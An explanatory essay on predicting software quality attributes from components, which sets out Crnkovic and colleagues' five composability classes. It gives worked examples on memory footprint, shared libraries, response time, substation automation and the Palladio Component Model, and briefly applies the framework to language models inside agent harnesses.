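# Classifying software quality attributes by how predictably they compose

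## Components, assemblies and the problem of predicting quality

Component-based software engineering means building software by joining existing parts. A team that needs a database, a toolkit for drawing windows and menus, and a way for programs to exchange messages can buy or download all three and write only the code that connects them. The team then knows what the product will do, but can less easily predict how fast it will run, how often it will fail and whether it will be safe, even when the makers have published good figures for each part.

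How hard it is to predict a software system's quality from its components depends on the quality. In *Concerning Predictability in Dependable Component-Based Systems* (2005), Ivica Crnkovic of Mälardalen University in Sweden and Magnus Larsson and Otto Preiss of the engineering company ABB sorted qualities into five classes by what an engineer has to know to calculate them for the whole system: the parts alone, the architecture, several different properties of the parts, the usage, or the surroundings. *Classification of quality attributes for predictability in component-based systems*, an earlier short workshop paper by Crnkovic and Larsson, set out the same five classes.

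### What an interface leaves out

A component is a separately developed part that an engineer integrates through its interface, usually without access to its implementation. Bachman, Bass and colleagues (2000), in *Technical Concepts of Component-Based Software Engineering*, a report from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, make opacity part of the definition for two reasons. Suppliers sell software as intellectual capital and do not want to disclose it, and buyers who cannot see implementation details cannot come to rely on ones that the supplier may later change. The definition also requires that a third party without the supplier's private knowledge be able to use the component.

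The buyer does see the interface. For a sorting component, it might list one service, "sort", with the type of data it takes and the form of the result. That is enough to establish whether the component fits. If two components have the same interface, an engineer can use either, and the program will compile and run. But ordinary programming languages cannot express speed, accuracy, availability or security in an interface, so the two components may differ in all of these without the buyer being able to see it.

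Bachman and colleagues think users will rely on qualities that the interface omits. Even if an interface could guarantee that sorting *N* records takes no more than *M* × log(*N*) units of time, each component would still have its own value of *M*. If one component's *M* is ten times another's, a job that takes two seconds with the faster component takes twenty with the slower one, though both meet the guarantee. A program written around the faster component may become unusable when someone swaps in the slower one. Bachman and colleagues use the term "property bleed" for cases like this, where the rest of the software comes to depend on a quality that the interface doesn't specify.

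David Garlan, Robert Allen and John Ockerbloom met the wider problem at Carnegie Mellon while building Aesop, a system that generates tools for software designers. Their 1995 paper, *Architectural Mismatch*, reports that they needed four standard pieces: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces, a mechanism for announcing events between tools, and a generator of code for remote procedure calls (calls from one program to another). They carefully chose pieces that the same compilers could process, that suited their machines, and that had each been used in several earlier projects. They expected the work to take six months and one person-year. It took two years and nearly five person-years, and the result was huge and slow. Saving a diagram of about twenty objects at first took several minutes, and starting even a minimal version took about three.

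Garlan and colleagues describe a single project that they built themselves, and much of the extra effort went into making the parts work together at all, which is a different failure from misjudging quality. The case is still useful because the team had the source code of every part, and the parts seemed to work well enough in initial tests. The team traced virtually all the trouble to conflicting assumptions built into the parts about their surroundings. One of the most serious conflicts was over which part held the main thread of control, which determines what runs next, and nobody would have found it by examining the database or the toolkit alone.

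Fourteen years later, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (2009) published a sequel, also called *Architectural Mismatch*. They reported much better standards and far more reuse, with developers drawing on thousands of existing lines of code for every line they wrote. Languages for describing architecture could by then record timing and resource consumption, but few people used them. Garlan and his colleagues expected mismatch to remain a problem.

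### The terms

An assembly is a set of components connected so that they interact. It may be part of a program or a whole one, and in some technologies an engineer can treat a finished assembly as a component of something larger. Crnkovic and colleagues reserve the word "system" for an assembly together with the environment in which it operates. Architecture covers which components connect to which, how they communicate, and how they share resources. A usage profile describes the kinds of input or request that a system receives and how often each occurs.

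In Aesop, the database is a component, and the four pieces joined by the team's own code are an assembly. The decision to let tools reach the database through remote calls is part of the architecture. The same assembly has two usage profiles if one designer saves every minute and another saves once a day. Aesop ran on a network file system that copied each whole file to the local workstation on opening, which is part of why large tools started slowly. The file system most naturally belongs to the environment, but an engineer could equally well count it as another component. The engineer has to decide where the assembly stops before any statement about what its speed depends on has a definite meaning.

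A quality attribute is a property, such as memory use, speed, reliability or safety, that bears on how well a system meets the needs of particular people. Preiss, Wegmann and Wong, in *On Quality Attribute Based Software Engineering*, give the example of an end user who wants speed and ease of use and development managers who want maintainable, reusable code. Running the program shows its speed, but ease of maintenance becomes apparent only over the life of the product.

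A required property is a need or wish that somebody has about a thing, while an exhibited property is one that somebody ascribes to the thing after evaluating it. *Predicting Quality Attributes in Component-based Software Systems* (Larsson, 2004) mentions an industrial robot whose specification gives 50,000 hours of work between failures. In a purchasing contract, that figure is a required property. It becomes an exhibited property once an evaluation supports it. Crnkovic and colleagues define evaluation broadly, to include direct measurement, studying related documents, and being persuaded by someone else that the thing has the property. A figure can therefore be "exhibited" even if nobody has measured it on the machine in question, so it matters how the figure was obtained. Predicting a property from the parts is one of the indirect ways to evaluate it.

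The other distinction is between a broad property and a version of it that someone can measure. Availability, the probability that a thing is ready when needed, is broad. Up-time is more specific, and the time between failures, which a person can record directly, is more specific still. The specific measure may leave out part of the broad property. If two machines each run for 1,000 hours between failures, but repairs take one hour on the first and 100 hours on the second, the first is available 99.9 per cent of the time and the second about 91 per cent. A buyer who compared only the time between failures would miss this difference.

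### Three ways to break a property down

Moving from availability to time between failures is one way to decompose a property into smaller ones. Engineers also use "decomposition" for at least two other things, and Preiss (2004), in *Foundations of Systems and Properties*, carefully distinguishes these meanings.

Quality standards divide quality into subcategories. ISO/IEC 9126-1, a 2001 international standard for software quality, starts with a few broad characteristics, divides each into subcharacteristics, and leaves users to divide those further until they reach something measurable. For example, efficiency includes resource utilisation, which can include power consumption. The resulting tree organises knowledge by helping a team remember which qualities it might care about and fix what each term means. The tree would be the same however many components the product had.

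Requirements analysts decompose goals. In Preiss's example, a bank wants the accounts behind its cash machines to be secure. The analysts interpret this as a demand for confidentiality, integrity (no improper changes to the data), or both. To achieve confidentiality, they decide that the machine must identify each user before authorising anything, which makes user identification a required property of the system. Each step makes the goal more definite, though the analysts could have chosen another means each time.

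Neither procedure tells anyone which parts of the product produce the quality. For that, an engineer has to relate the property of the whole to the components and to their interaction, which Preiss calls realization-oriented decomposition. Power consumption is again his example, now in a different role. If a system has two components, one drawing 3 watts and the other 5, the system draws

*P*(system) = *P*(component 1) + *P*(component 2) = 3 + 5 = 8 watts.

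A composition function is a rule like this one, which calculates a property of the assembly from its inputs. Here the function is addition, and the inputs are the same property measured on each part. If the product may draw no more than 6 watts, an engineer can use the function, but not the tree of subcategories, to calculate that the present design exceeds the limit by 2 watts and that replacing the 5-watt part with a 2-watt part would bring the total down to 5.

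The classification by Crnkovic and colleagues concerns only this last kind of decomposition. They present power consumption as the simplest case, and their scheme is interesting because of how quickly other qualities depart from it. Another example from Preiss hints at the difficulty. An air-traffic controller asks for a display that shows aircraft positions without distortion. This requires the position sensors to report at some minimum rate. But nobody can assign that rate to a particular component, or to the process that links several of them, without knowing how the control system is built.

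### Why anyone wants to predict

If engineers cannot calculate a quality from the parts, they have to build the assembly and measure it. Larsson accepts that extensive testing can secure a product's quality, but calls it expensive and not very efficient. Problems surface late, in the final test phase or, worse, at the customer's site. Testing some qualities is also very slow. A single robot running day and night needs more than five and a half years to complete 50,000 hours. A manufacturer can shorten this by running many robots side by side, but has to measure the quality again for each new version of the software.

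The problem is worse when there are several candidates for each component. The Aesop team had numerous candidates for each of its four pieces. Five for each would have allowed 625 possible assemblies, too many to prototype in order to find the fastest. With a composition function and twenty measurements, one per candidate, an engineer could compare them all on paper. The time saved grows with every later product that reuses the same parts, and saving time was much of the reason for buying ready-made parts. Bachman and colleagues go further, arguing that predicting the whole from its parts is fundamental to every mature engineering discipline, though they add that even the most mature disciplines have limits on what they can predict and how accurately.

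Larsson lists four requirements for predicting a property of an assembly. The first is a theory of the property, such as the rule that the components' wattages add up. Suppliers also need a way to state the relevant facts about their components, and there must be an agreed way to translate those statements into the terms of the theory. Finally, someone must be able to measure the property, both on the components to obtain the inputs and on the assembly to check the predictions. Prediction therefore still requires testing. An engineer tests several assemblies to gain confidence in the theory, and may then rely on it for assemblies that nobody has tested.

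The second item on the list, getting suppliers to state the facts, is difficult. Components rarely come with figures for their quality, and the figures may depend on one another: a service may be fast at one level of security and slow at a higher one. Bachman and colleagues note that *N* such properties allow up to 2 to the power *N* combinations, or 1,024 for ten properties. Even if most of these are meaningless, no supplier will document the rest in full. Bachman and colleagues favour a more modest idea from the software researcher Mary Shaw, who proposed that a component carry "credentials", each giving a property's name, its value, and how much confidence that value warrants. Buyers could then at least distinguish measured inputs to a calculation from guesses.

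The same problem arises for products built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to a request. Developers place the model in a harness, the surrounding software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and control flow. A model in a harness that lets it take actions in a loop is an agent. In the terms above, the model is a component and the agent is an assembly. Evaluators commonly measure the model's refusal rate, which is the share of a stated set of harmful requests that it declines to carry out. They also measure its capability, which is what it can accomplish, by its success on stated tasks under stated conditions. Can they infer the refusal rate or capability of a system from measurements of the model it is built on?

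## The five classes, and properties that simply add up

Measurements of a model would be enough to predict a system's refusal rate if the composition function for refusal needed no other inputs. The five classes differ in what other inputs a property's composition function needs.

If a property is directly composable, its value for the assembly is "a function of, and only of" the components' values for the same property. An engineer can calculate the memory use of the whole, for example, from the memory use of each part. An architecture-related property depends on a single property of the components and on how they connect. One example is scalability, or how well a program copes with growing numbers of users. A derived property depends on several different properties of the components. The longest delay between an input and the response to it, for example, depends on how long each component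 takes to run and how often it runs. A usage-dependent property varies with the usage profile, so the same program may be reliable for one customer and unreliable for another. An environment-dependent property (a "system environment context property" in the original) also depends on the state of the world around the system. Safety is an example, because behaviour that is harmless in one place can be catastrophic in another.

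The table gives the general form of each composition function. *A* is the assembly, *S* the system, *c*₁ to *c*ₙ the components and *P* the property. The last column draws on slides from July 2004 in which Crnkovic and Larsson paired each definition with its consequence for the engineer.

| Class | Composition function | What an engineer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Directly composable | P(A) = f(P(c₁), …, P(cₙ)) | The property's value for each component |
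| Architecture-related | P(A) = f(P(c₁), …, P(cₙ), SA) | The same, and the software architecture SA |
| Derived | P(A) = f(P₁(c₁), …, P₁(cₙ), …, Pₖ(c₁), …, Pₖ(cₙ)) | Several properties of each component, and how they relate |
| Usage-dependent | P(A, U) = f(P(c₁, U′₁), …, P(cₙ, U′ₙ)) | The usage profile U of the assembly, and the profile U′ that each component receives as a result |
| Environment-dependent | P(S, U, E) = f(P(c₁, U′₁), …, P(cₙ, U′ₙ), E) | The usage profiles, and the state E of the surroundings |

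The step from U to U′ is easy to overlook. If a shop's website has 1,000 visitors an hour and one in fifty buys something, the payment component handles 20 requests an hour, and the engineer needs figures for it at that load.

The letter f stands for a different function in each case, and the classification does not supply it. Crnkovic and colleagues warn that even in the first class the function may be hard or impossible to express formally. It also depends on the component technology (the tools and conventions for joining the parts), which their formulas leave out. An engineer who knows a property's class knows what information to collect, but still has to find a way to combine it.

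The scheme changed slightly between versions. In the 2004 workshop paper, Crnkovic and Larsson gave the fourth and fifth classes the same formula, so the surroundings appeared in the fifth class's definition but not in its formula. The slides and the 2005 chapter include them in the formula. The slides also make derived properties depend on the architecture, whereas the chapter's definition mentions only the properties of the components. The slides' wording seems more realistic, since even the delay between input and response depends on which component waits for which.

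### Adding up memory

The standard example of the first class is memory footprint, the fixed amount of memory that a program takes up. The composition function is a sum:

*M*(A) = *M*(c₁) + *M*(c₂) + … + *M*(cₙ) = Σ*M*(cᵢ).

Components of 2, 3 and 7 MB make a 12 MB assembly, regardless of the order in which they connect or how often the assembly runs. A supplier can therefore publish one number per component, valid in every product that uses that component. In embedded systems (computers built into machines), developers usually assemble the software before it runs, so each *M*(cᵢ) is constant, or at least constant for each choice of settings.

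Philips built televisions and DVD players with Koala, a component model that van Ommering (1998) presented in *Koala, a Component Model for Consumer Electronics Product Software*. Koala components are source code, and a compiler turns them and their connections into a single program. Some connections need extra "glue" code, so a calculation of memory has to include the size of the glue, along with the settings of the interfaces and the variants that each component offers. If glue is the only complication, the formula becomes

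*M*(A) = Σ*M*(cᵢ) + *G*,

where *G* is the total size of the glue.

Crnkovic and colleagues treat glue as something that the component technology determines, and keep memory in the first class. This is doubtful, because the technology may fix the number of bytes per connection, but the architecture determines the number of connections. If each connection takes 10 KB, four components need 30 KB of glue in a chain, but 60 KB if each connects to all the others. Strictly, then, memory in Koala is an architecture-related property, though ignoring the glue causes only a small error if it is small compared with the components.

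Developers have made such predictions for Koala. Larsson describes how they gave each component an additional interface that supplied figures for its memory use. He calls the method very effective and accurate, but developers had to build the interface into every component at design time. They could not attach the figures to existing components, which limits the method's use for anyone buying components from elsewhere.

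Memory that a program claims while it runs is more difficult. The engineer can still add up the components, but *M*(cᵢ) may now depend on the usage profile: an image viewer needs more memory for ten photographs than for one. One remedy is to give each component a budget. If the technology or the design stops each component from claiming more than a fixed maximum, then

*M*(A) ≤ Σ*M*ₘₐₓ(cᵢ).

With limits of 8, 12 and 20 MB, the assembly will never need more than 40 MB for its components. The software will therefore fit on a device with 64 MB, but the limits can't be used to predict its typical memory use. *Scenario-based prediction of run-time resource consumption in component-based software systems* (2003) proposes combining estimates for the components and applying them to scenarios that model how the program runs. This produces a prediction for each scenario, but somebody has to choose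 realistic ones. Without fixed limits, run-time memory is a usage-dependent property, although the 2005 chapter discusses it under the first class.

### Assemblies as parts of larger assemblies

The software in a television might contain one assembly for tuning and another for menus. If the tuning assembly has components of 2 and 3 MB and the menu assembly has components of 4 and 6 MB, an engineer can add all four numbers to get 15 MB, or add the subtotals of 5 and 10 MB. With *k* assemblies,

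*M*(A) = Σ*M*(Aᵢ) = ΣΣ*M*(cᵢⱼ),

where cᵢⱼ is the *j*th component of the *i*th assembly. Whoever supplies the tuning assembly can label it "5 MB", and the buyer never has to look inside. This works even where the component technology cannot treat a finished assembly as a new component, because the calculation depends on the kind of property and not on how developers package the parts.

Crnkovic and colleagues conclude that directly composable properties are recursive by definition, meaning that an engineer can apply the same rule at each level. That holds for sums, but their definition does not guarantee it for every function, and the average is a counterexample. If three components have complexity scores of 2, 2 and 8, and an assembly's score is the mean of its parts, the assembly scores 4. But if the first two components are grouped into their own assembly, that assembly scores 2, and the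 mean of 2 and 8 is 5. The mean fits the definition because it depends only on the scores of the parts, yet the result changes with the grouping. Weighting each score by component size would solve the problem, but size is a second property, so the average would then be a derived property.

For derived properties, the difficulty is more general. The composition function needs several inputs but gives only one output, so some inputs are missing at the next level up. For example, if a portable device's modules pool their batteries, its battery life is the total capacity divided by the total power draw. A module with 20 watt-hours that draws 5 watts lasts 4 hours, and so does a module with 200 watt-hours that draws 50 watts. Connecting the smaller module to a third, which has 60 watt-hours and draws 5 watts, gives a device that lasts 80/10 = 8 hours. Connecting the larger one to the third module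 instead gives 260/55, or about 4.7 hours. Knowing only that a module lasts 4 hours is therefore not enough to calculate the battery life of the combined device.

The engineer could avoid this by recording capacity and power draw for every module, since both simply add. Such a workaround is not always available. In an example from Crnkovic and colleagues, each component has a longest possible running time, but if the components run at different intervals, the assembly has no such figure, so the engineer has no value to use at the next level of assembly.

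### Parts that share

Adding up the components' memory assumes that they share none of it. Suppose that two components take 10 MB each, and that both figures include the same 4 MB library. If the assembly keeps a single copy of the library, it needs 6 + 6 + 4 = 16 MB, whereas two 10 MB components with nothing in common need 20 MB. The component sizes are the same in both cases but the totals differ, so no function of those sizes alone can be right for both. Taken literally, the words "a function of, and only of" exclude memory footprint from the first class as soon as components can share code.

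Can engineers save the sum by measuring the components differently? Programs on Android, Google's operating system for phones, share a great deal of memory while they run, and Android Developers' *Fundamental concepts* describes several ways to count it. If the two components are separate running programs, the counts work out as follows:

| Count | Treatment of shared memory | First program | Second program | Sum |
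|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident set size | Counts in full for every program | 10 MB | 10 MB | 20 MB |
| Unique set size | Does not count | 6 MB | 6 MB | 12 MB |
| Proportional set size | Divides equally among the programs that use it | 8 MB | 8 MB | 16 MB |
| Memory control group charge | Counts for the program that used it first | 10 MB | 6 MB | 16 MB |

Only the last two methods give the right total, and neither measures a property of one program alone. If a third program starts using the library, the proportional figure for each of the first two falls from 8 MB to about 7.3 MB, though neither program has changed. Android Developers warn against using the proportional figure to compare the same program at different times. Under the last method, the two programs' figures swap if the second program loads the library first. Accountants have the same trouble with overheads. They can divide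 the rent between two departments so that the shares add up, but they cannot work out from the shares what closing one department would save.

In practice, the size of the error depends on how much the parts share. Siegmund, Rosenmüller and colleagues (2012), in *Scalable prediction of non-functional properties in software product lines*, tested simple addition on nine product lines, which are families of programs that developers generate from common code by switching features on and off. The product lines ranged from a small list-handling component to a selection of features from the Linux kernel. They estimated each feature's size by building one version with it and one without, then added the sizes of the chosen features to predict the footprint of other versions.

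The mean error was 21.3 per cent. Most of it came from Violet, a diagram editor with 100 features, many of which rely on the same pieces of code. Without Violet the mean error was 5.5 per cent, so simple addition was a fair approximation for most of these programs. When Siegmund and colleagues also measured the combinations of features that they knew to interact, the mean error for all nine families fell to about 0.2 per cent. These were features within one body of code, though, and the errors for separately bought components could be larger or smaller.

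The correction has to match how the components share code. Three 10 MB components that use the same 4 MB library need 3 × 6 + 4 = 22 MB. An engineer who starts from 30 MB and subtracts 4 MB for each of the three pairs gets 18 MB, which is too low because only two copies of the library are redundant. Siegmund and colleagues ran into this problem with Violet when they measured every pair of features and added all the corrections. The mean error across the nine families rose to 80.5 per cent, compared with 0.23 per cent without Violet. They could repair the Violet predictions because they knew which features used which pieces of code, but the buyer of a closed component often doesn't know this. Sharing also makes the sum unreliable at higher levels. Adding a 10 MB component to an assembly labelled "16 MB" might take 10 MB more or only 6 MB, depending on whether the new component uses the same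 library.

Components can also share memory by using it at different times. Two components that each need 10 MB at their busiest need 20 MB together only if they are busy at the same moment. If *m*ᵢ(*t*) is the memory that component *i* uses at time *t*, then

maxₜ Σ*m*ᵢ(*t*) ≤ Σ maxₜ *m*ᵢ(*t*).

The left side is the peak of the total, which determines how much memory the device needs, and the right side is the sum of the separate peaks.

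The gap between the two can be wide. *Determining Maximum Stack Usage in Preemptive Shared Stack Systems* (Hänninen, Mäki-Turja and colleagues, 2006) studies a kind of control software used in vehicles. Its tasks share one stack, an area of memory for temporary data. When an urgent task interrupts a less urgent one, it puts its data on top of the stack and removes them when it finishes. The traditional way to size the stack is to add up the largest requirement at each priority level. This assumes that tasks from all the levels can interrupt one another in a single chain.

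Often the tasks cannot all be on the stack at once. If three tasks at different priorities need 4, 3 and 5 KB, the traditional method reserves 12 KB. But if the second task always finishes before the third starts, the worst case is the first task with the third on top of it, or 9 KB. Hänninen and colleagues used the tasks' start times and longest response times to work out which interruptions could occur, which typically reduced the stack memory needed by about 70 per cent compared with the traditional method. The traditional sum was still a safe upper limit. The smaller figure depends on the schedule by which the tasks share the processor, which is part of the architecture.

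Siegmund and colleagues also tried to predict peak memory in six programs by adding up features. The mean error was 13.6 per cent. They had planned to include a seventh program, the compression tool RAR, but dropped it because repeated measurements of the same configuration differed by 50 to 100 per cent, so they could not assign a stable value to any one feature.

The memory that AI models need follows much the same pattern. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, take up a fixed amount of memory. If a computer keeps two models loaded, one with 10 GB of weights and the other with 4 GB, it needs 14 GB for the weights. Two agents that share one loaded copy of the 10 GB model need 10 GB for weights, not 20. Even a single model also needs working memory for its inputs, and the amount depends on how long they are and how many requests arrive at once.

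Components that share no code or data can still affect one another by competing for resources such as memory. When a phone has plenty of free memory, using another 50 MB may make no noticeable difference. Once memory runs out, Android starts moving data and shutting programs down to free some, and a small addition can make the phone unresponsive. The speed a supplier measured for a component on an otherwise idle phone would then no longer apply.

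Direct composition therefore assumes that the parts neither share nor compete, so that each uses as much in the assembly as it would alone. The workshop paper recognises no assumptions beyond the component figures and the technology. The 2005 chapter adds that the components must comply with restrictions on how they allocate memory, and that a component technology can build these in. Engineers can thus make the assumption true by design. If each of the two 10 MB components gets a private copy of the library, the assembly takes exactly 20 MB and the sum is correct again, but the assembly uses 4 MB more than it would with a shared copy. Conventional systems likewise give every task its own stack, which makes the total easy to calculate. With many tasks, the separate stacks can take up more memory than small embedded computers can often spare.

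## Performance: when the architecture enters the calculation

Engineers can give each component its own memory, but components usually have to share processors, network connections and databases. An assembly's response time therefore depends on how fast each component works and how long components wait for one another.

Suppose a job is split among three components that need 10, 20 and 30 ms. If each needs the result of the one before, the job takes 60 ms. If all three can work at once on separate processors, it takes 30 ms, the time of the slowest. If the first has to finish before the other two can start together, it takes 40 ms. The component times are the same in each case, so no function of those times alone can give the right total for all three arrangements.

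Response time is an architecture-related property because the architecture determines which function to use, a sum for the chain and a maximum for the three working side by side. Crnkovic and colleagues note that designers often use the architecture to improve such a property without changing any component.

Rearranging the parts may improve one measure of performance without changing another. If the chain also has a processor for each component, it can start a new job every 30 ms while earlier ones are still in progress. It then completes about 33 jobs a second, the same as the side-by-side arrangement, although each job takes twice as long.

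### Clients, threads and a database

The scheme's own example is a web application. Clients send requests to a server, where components carry out the company's business, such as placing an order, and read or change records in a database. The server runs these components in threads, which are separate lines of execution that can proceed at the same time. For *x* clients and *y* threads, the time per transaction is

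*T*/*N* = *ax* + *bx*/*y* + *cy*.

The first term represents requests competing for the server, including network delay, and it grows with the number of clients. The second represents accepted requests competing for a thread. With 100 clients and 5 threads, there are 20 clients per thread, and adding threads shortens the wait. But the threads also compete for the database, so each extra thread increases the third term.

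With *a* = 0.1 ms, *b* = 4 ms, *c* = 1 ms and 100 clients, the formula gives these times:

| Threads | Reaching the server | Waiting for a thread | Competing for the database | Time per transaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 ms | 80 ms | 5 ms | 95 ms |
| 10 | 10 ms | 40 ms | 10 ms | 60 ms |
| 20 | 10 ms | 20 ms | 20 ms | 50 ms |
| 40 | 10 ms | 10 ms | 40 ms | 60 ms |
| 80 | 10 ms | 5 ms | 80 ms | 95 ms |

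To find the best number of threads, an engineer sets the derivative with respect to *y* to zero:

−*bx*/*y*² + *c* = 0, so *y* = √(*bx*/*c*) = √400 = 20.

A server with five threads is as slow as one with eighty. With five, requests wait for a free thread, and with eighty, the threads contend for the database. The best number of threads also depends on the number of clients. For 400 clients it is 40, which gives 120 ms, whereas a server still running 20 threads would take 140 ms.

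The constants *a*, *b* and *c* belong to a particular implementation, so an engineer has to measure them. If tests with 100 clients give 95, 50 and 95 ms for 5, 20 and 80 threads, the engineer can solve three equations for the three constants and get the values used above. The formula then predicts 60 ms for 10 threads, which nobody has tested. Its prediction for 400 clients is less certain, because all three tests used the same number of clients and so can't show whether the first term, 10 ms in these tests, grows with that number. If that term were a fixed cost, 400 clients and 40 threads would take 90 ms, not the predicted 120 ms.

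The prediction is therefore partly empirical. The engineer measures one application in a few configurations and calculates how it will behave in others. This is useful for tuning, but the engineer can't use the formula to calculate the application's speed from suppliers' figures, because it doesn't include the speed of any component. A faster database component would presumably lower *c*, but the engineer would have to measure again to find out by how much.

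The example also fits its class rather loosely. The number of people using a website at once is more naturally part of its usage profile, but Crnkovic and colleagues treat the number of clients as a variable feature of the architecture. An advertising campaign that brought in more users could slow the application down without anyone changing its components, their connections or the number of threads.

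### Predicting delays in an electricity substation

The Software Engineering Institute tried to predict delays from measurements of individual components. In *Packaging Predictable Assembly*, Hissam, Moreno and colleagues proposed a package containing both the tools for joining components and a method for calculating some property of the result. Such a package limits developers to assemblies that the method can handle.

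*Predictable Assembly of Substation Automation Systems* (Larsson, Wallnau and colleagues, 2002) describes how the Institute worked with ABB to apply the idea to the software that controls electricity substations. One component opens a circuit breaker when it detects excessive current. If this takes longer than 100 ms, equipment further down the line may be destroyed, since the current in a short circuit can reach 50,000 amperes.

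Larsson, who took part in the work, describes two sets of tests. The first concerned the operator's screen. This software had a single thread, so only one component could run at a time, and the team predicted the delay by adding up the execution times of the components along a request's path, which the architecture determines. Two assemblies of five test components each, connected in different ways, took 1,071 and 3,553 ms. Each component could call several others, so the connections determined how often each one ran. The predictions were 1,210 and 3,996 ms, both about 13 per cent too high. This missed the team's goal of an average error below 10 per cent, but the calculation captured most of the difference between the two assemblies.

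A simpler test arranged the components in a straight chain. The prediction error was below 1 per cent for one component, 20 per cent for fifty and 33 per cent for a hundred. A chain of a thousand should have taken about 10 seconds but took nearly 60. The team traced the fault to code in the test components that kept the processor busy. This code took longer the more often it ran, so a component measured alone was faster than the same component in a long chain. After the team corrected the code, the error was about 4 per cent for a hundred components and 2 per cent for a thousand. Adding the components' times was a correct way to predict the total, provided each component took as long in the assembly as it did alone.

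The predictions had a mean error of 4.8 per cent over eleven assemblies. The team then stopped work on the operator's screen, partly because it found that real buttons and meters took about a thousandth as long as the corresponding controller components. The predictions therefore concerned a negligible part of the delay.

In the controller software, several tasks share a processor and the more urgent ones go first. In one test assembly, a long task ran four components of about 5 ms each every 400 ms, and a short task ran a single 5 ms component every 200 ms. The long task had priority, so when both were due at once, the short task waited 20 ms and finished after 25 ms. The next time, the short task was due alone and took 5 ms, so it averaged about 15 ms. From the components' measured execution times, the team's simulation predicted an average of 15.85 ms, and the measured average was 15.845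 ms. With the same components and the same total work, giving the short task priority would have made it finish in 5 ms every time and the long task in 25 ms instead of 20.

To test how well such predictions held in general, the team wrote a program that generated assemblies of 2 to 50 components, varying the number of tasks, how often they ran, how long the components took and how the components were connected. They measured each component on its own, predicted each task's average delay, and then ran each assembly at least 30 times. They wanted a mean error below 5 per cent, with at least 80 per cent of predictions within that limit.

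In the first round, the team made 65 predictions for 32 assemblies. The mean error was 3.8 per cent, which met the first goal, but only about three-quarters of the predictions were within 5 per cent, and the worst was off by 31 per cent. The team found that the component technology allowed assemblies that did not match the model used for the calculation. After correcting this fault, they tested 75 assemblies and made 156 predictions. The mean error fell to 0.51 per cent and the largest error to about 8 per cent.

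The team summarised results like these in a "statistical label", which Larsson compares to the nutrition label on a drinks can. In his example, eight out of ten predictions fall within 1 per cent of the measured value, with a confidence of just over 99 per cent, based on a sample of 75 assemblies. A buyer can use this label to judge how far to trust the calculation that combines the components' figures, while Mary Shaw's proposed credentials would help the buyer judge each component's figure.

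These results are very good, but they cover a narrow case. The generated components only used up processor time, and Larsson concedes that there is no evidence that the sample represents the assemblies people will actually build. The predictions also hold only for the computer on which the team measured the components. And they are averages, whereas the 100 ms limit on the circuit breaker applies to the longest delay, which requires a different calculation. A later experiment by Hissam, Moreno and colleagues (2008) was closer to practice. They predicted whether threads in a real-time system would meet their deadlines, and the system included a large body of older code, which they had to model from the available documentation and from observing it run.

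### Why one number is not enough

The Institute measured the components again on each new machine. A supplier cannot do this for every buyer, so what should it publish about a component's speed?

The Palladio Component Model is a language for describing components and designs, with tools that calculate response times before anyone builds the system. Koziolek, Happe and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Performance of Software Architecture Models with the Palladio Component Model* that suppliers control only a component's implementation. Its speed also depends on the hardware and operating system, on what users ask of it and how often, and on the speed of any other services it calls. Because suppliers can't know these three factors in advance, in Palladio they describe speed as a function of them, and the buyer fills in the values.

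An example from Brosig, Meier and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Model-Driven Performance Analysis and Simulation of Component-based Architectures*, shows what such a description contains. A component receives a number and a list. It calls one outside service and then does 1,000 units of processing. If the number is zero or more, it calls a second service once for each item in the list, and if the number is negative, it calls a third service once. Its average time for a request is then

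*T* = *t*₁ + 1,000/*s* + *p* × *n* × *t*₂ + (1 − *p*) × *t*₃,

where *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ are the times of the three services, *s* is the speed of the processor, *n* is the length of the list and *p* is the share of requests in which the number is zero or more.

In the example, *p* is 0.8 and *n* is 10. If the three services take 5, 2 and 30 ms and the processor handles 100 units per millisecond, the average time is 5 + 10 + 16 + 6 = 37 ms. Changing one input at a time gives very different results:

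| Change | Average time |
|---|---|
| None | 37 ms |
| Processor twice as fast | 32 ms |
| Second service twice as fast | 29 ms |
| Lists of 100 items | 181 ms |

A supplier who published "37 ms" would mislead most buyers, but the formula is correct for all of them. Buyers also learn from the formula which services the component calls and how often, which an ordinary interface doesn't show. The algorithm stays hidden, so the component remains largely opaque.

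The formula applies to a request that runs alone on the machine. When requests arrive faster, they also have to queue. In the simplest textbook model, where requests arrive at random and need varying amounts of work, the average response time is *S*/(1 − *λS*), where *S* is the average time to serve one request and *λ* is the arrival rate. If *S* is 10 ms, the average response time is 20 ms at 50 requests a second and 100 ms at 90 a second. Palladio's tools account for queues by translating the whole description into a model of this general kind or by simulating the system.

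The inputs come from four groups of people. Component developers write the functions, and the software architect specifies how the components connect. Whoever installs the system describes the processors and the network, and people who know the business estimate how many users there will be and what they will send. The tools can combine these inputs without anyone measuring the finished system, but an error in any of them will affect the result.

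### How well Palladio works in practice

Writing functions for reusable components takes more effort than modelling a single system from scratch. Three experiments with 47 computer science students tested whether the extra effort is worthwhile. The first compared three older methods that model a whole system at once. Two gave accurate predictions, and the third overestimated. The second compared one of the accurate methods, Software Performance Engineering, with Palladio. Students could produce accurate models with both, but Palladio models took about 1.25 times as long to create in a comparison with 19 students. In the third experiment, the effort of reusing a finished component model did not depend on how complicated the component was inside. The extra effort is therefore worthwhile for complicated components that several products will use, and probably not for simple ones. The exercises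 covered only part of what performance engineers do, and students may not be typical of performance engineers.

The method used to solve a model can introduce errors even if the model is right. Brosig and colleagues compared faster methods with Palladio's reference simulation in four case studies. By "accuracy" they mean how closely a result agrees with the model, so a prediction can be perfectly accurate in their sense and still be wrong about the running system if a supplier's function or a usage estimate is wrong.

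One source of error they identify is that the faster methods treat repeated uses of the same input as independent. Suppose one setting, switched on in half of all requests, adds 10 ms at each of two points. Half the requests then take 20 ms longer, and the rest are unaffected. A method that treats the two points as independent correctly predicts an average delay of 10 ms, but it would mislead an engineer who cares about the slowest requests, because it predicts a 20 ms delay for only a quarter of requests.

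A supplier who cannot write a function could instead publish several measurements, each with the conditions under which it holds. *Managing Extra-Functional Properties in Component-Based Development of Embedded Systems* (Sentilles 2012), a thesis that Crnkovic helped to supervise, presents a way to attach several values of one property to a component, each tied to its context. Engineers can then compare measurements and estimates from different sources. But a set of values covers only the conditions that somebody has tried. A buyer whose lists have 50 items can calculate the time from a Palladio function, but would have to guess it from measurements for lists of 10 and 100 items.

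### Which class performance belongs to

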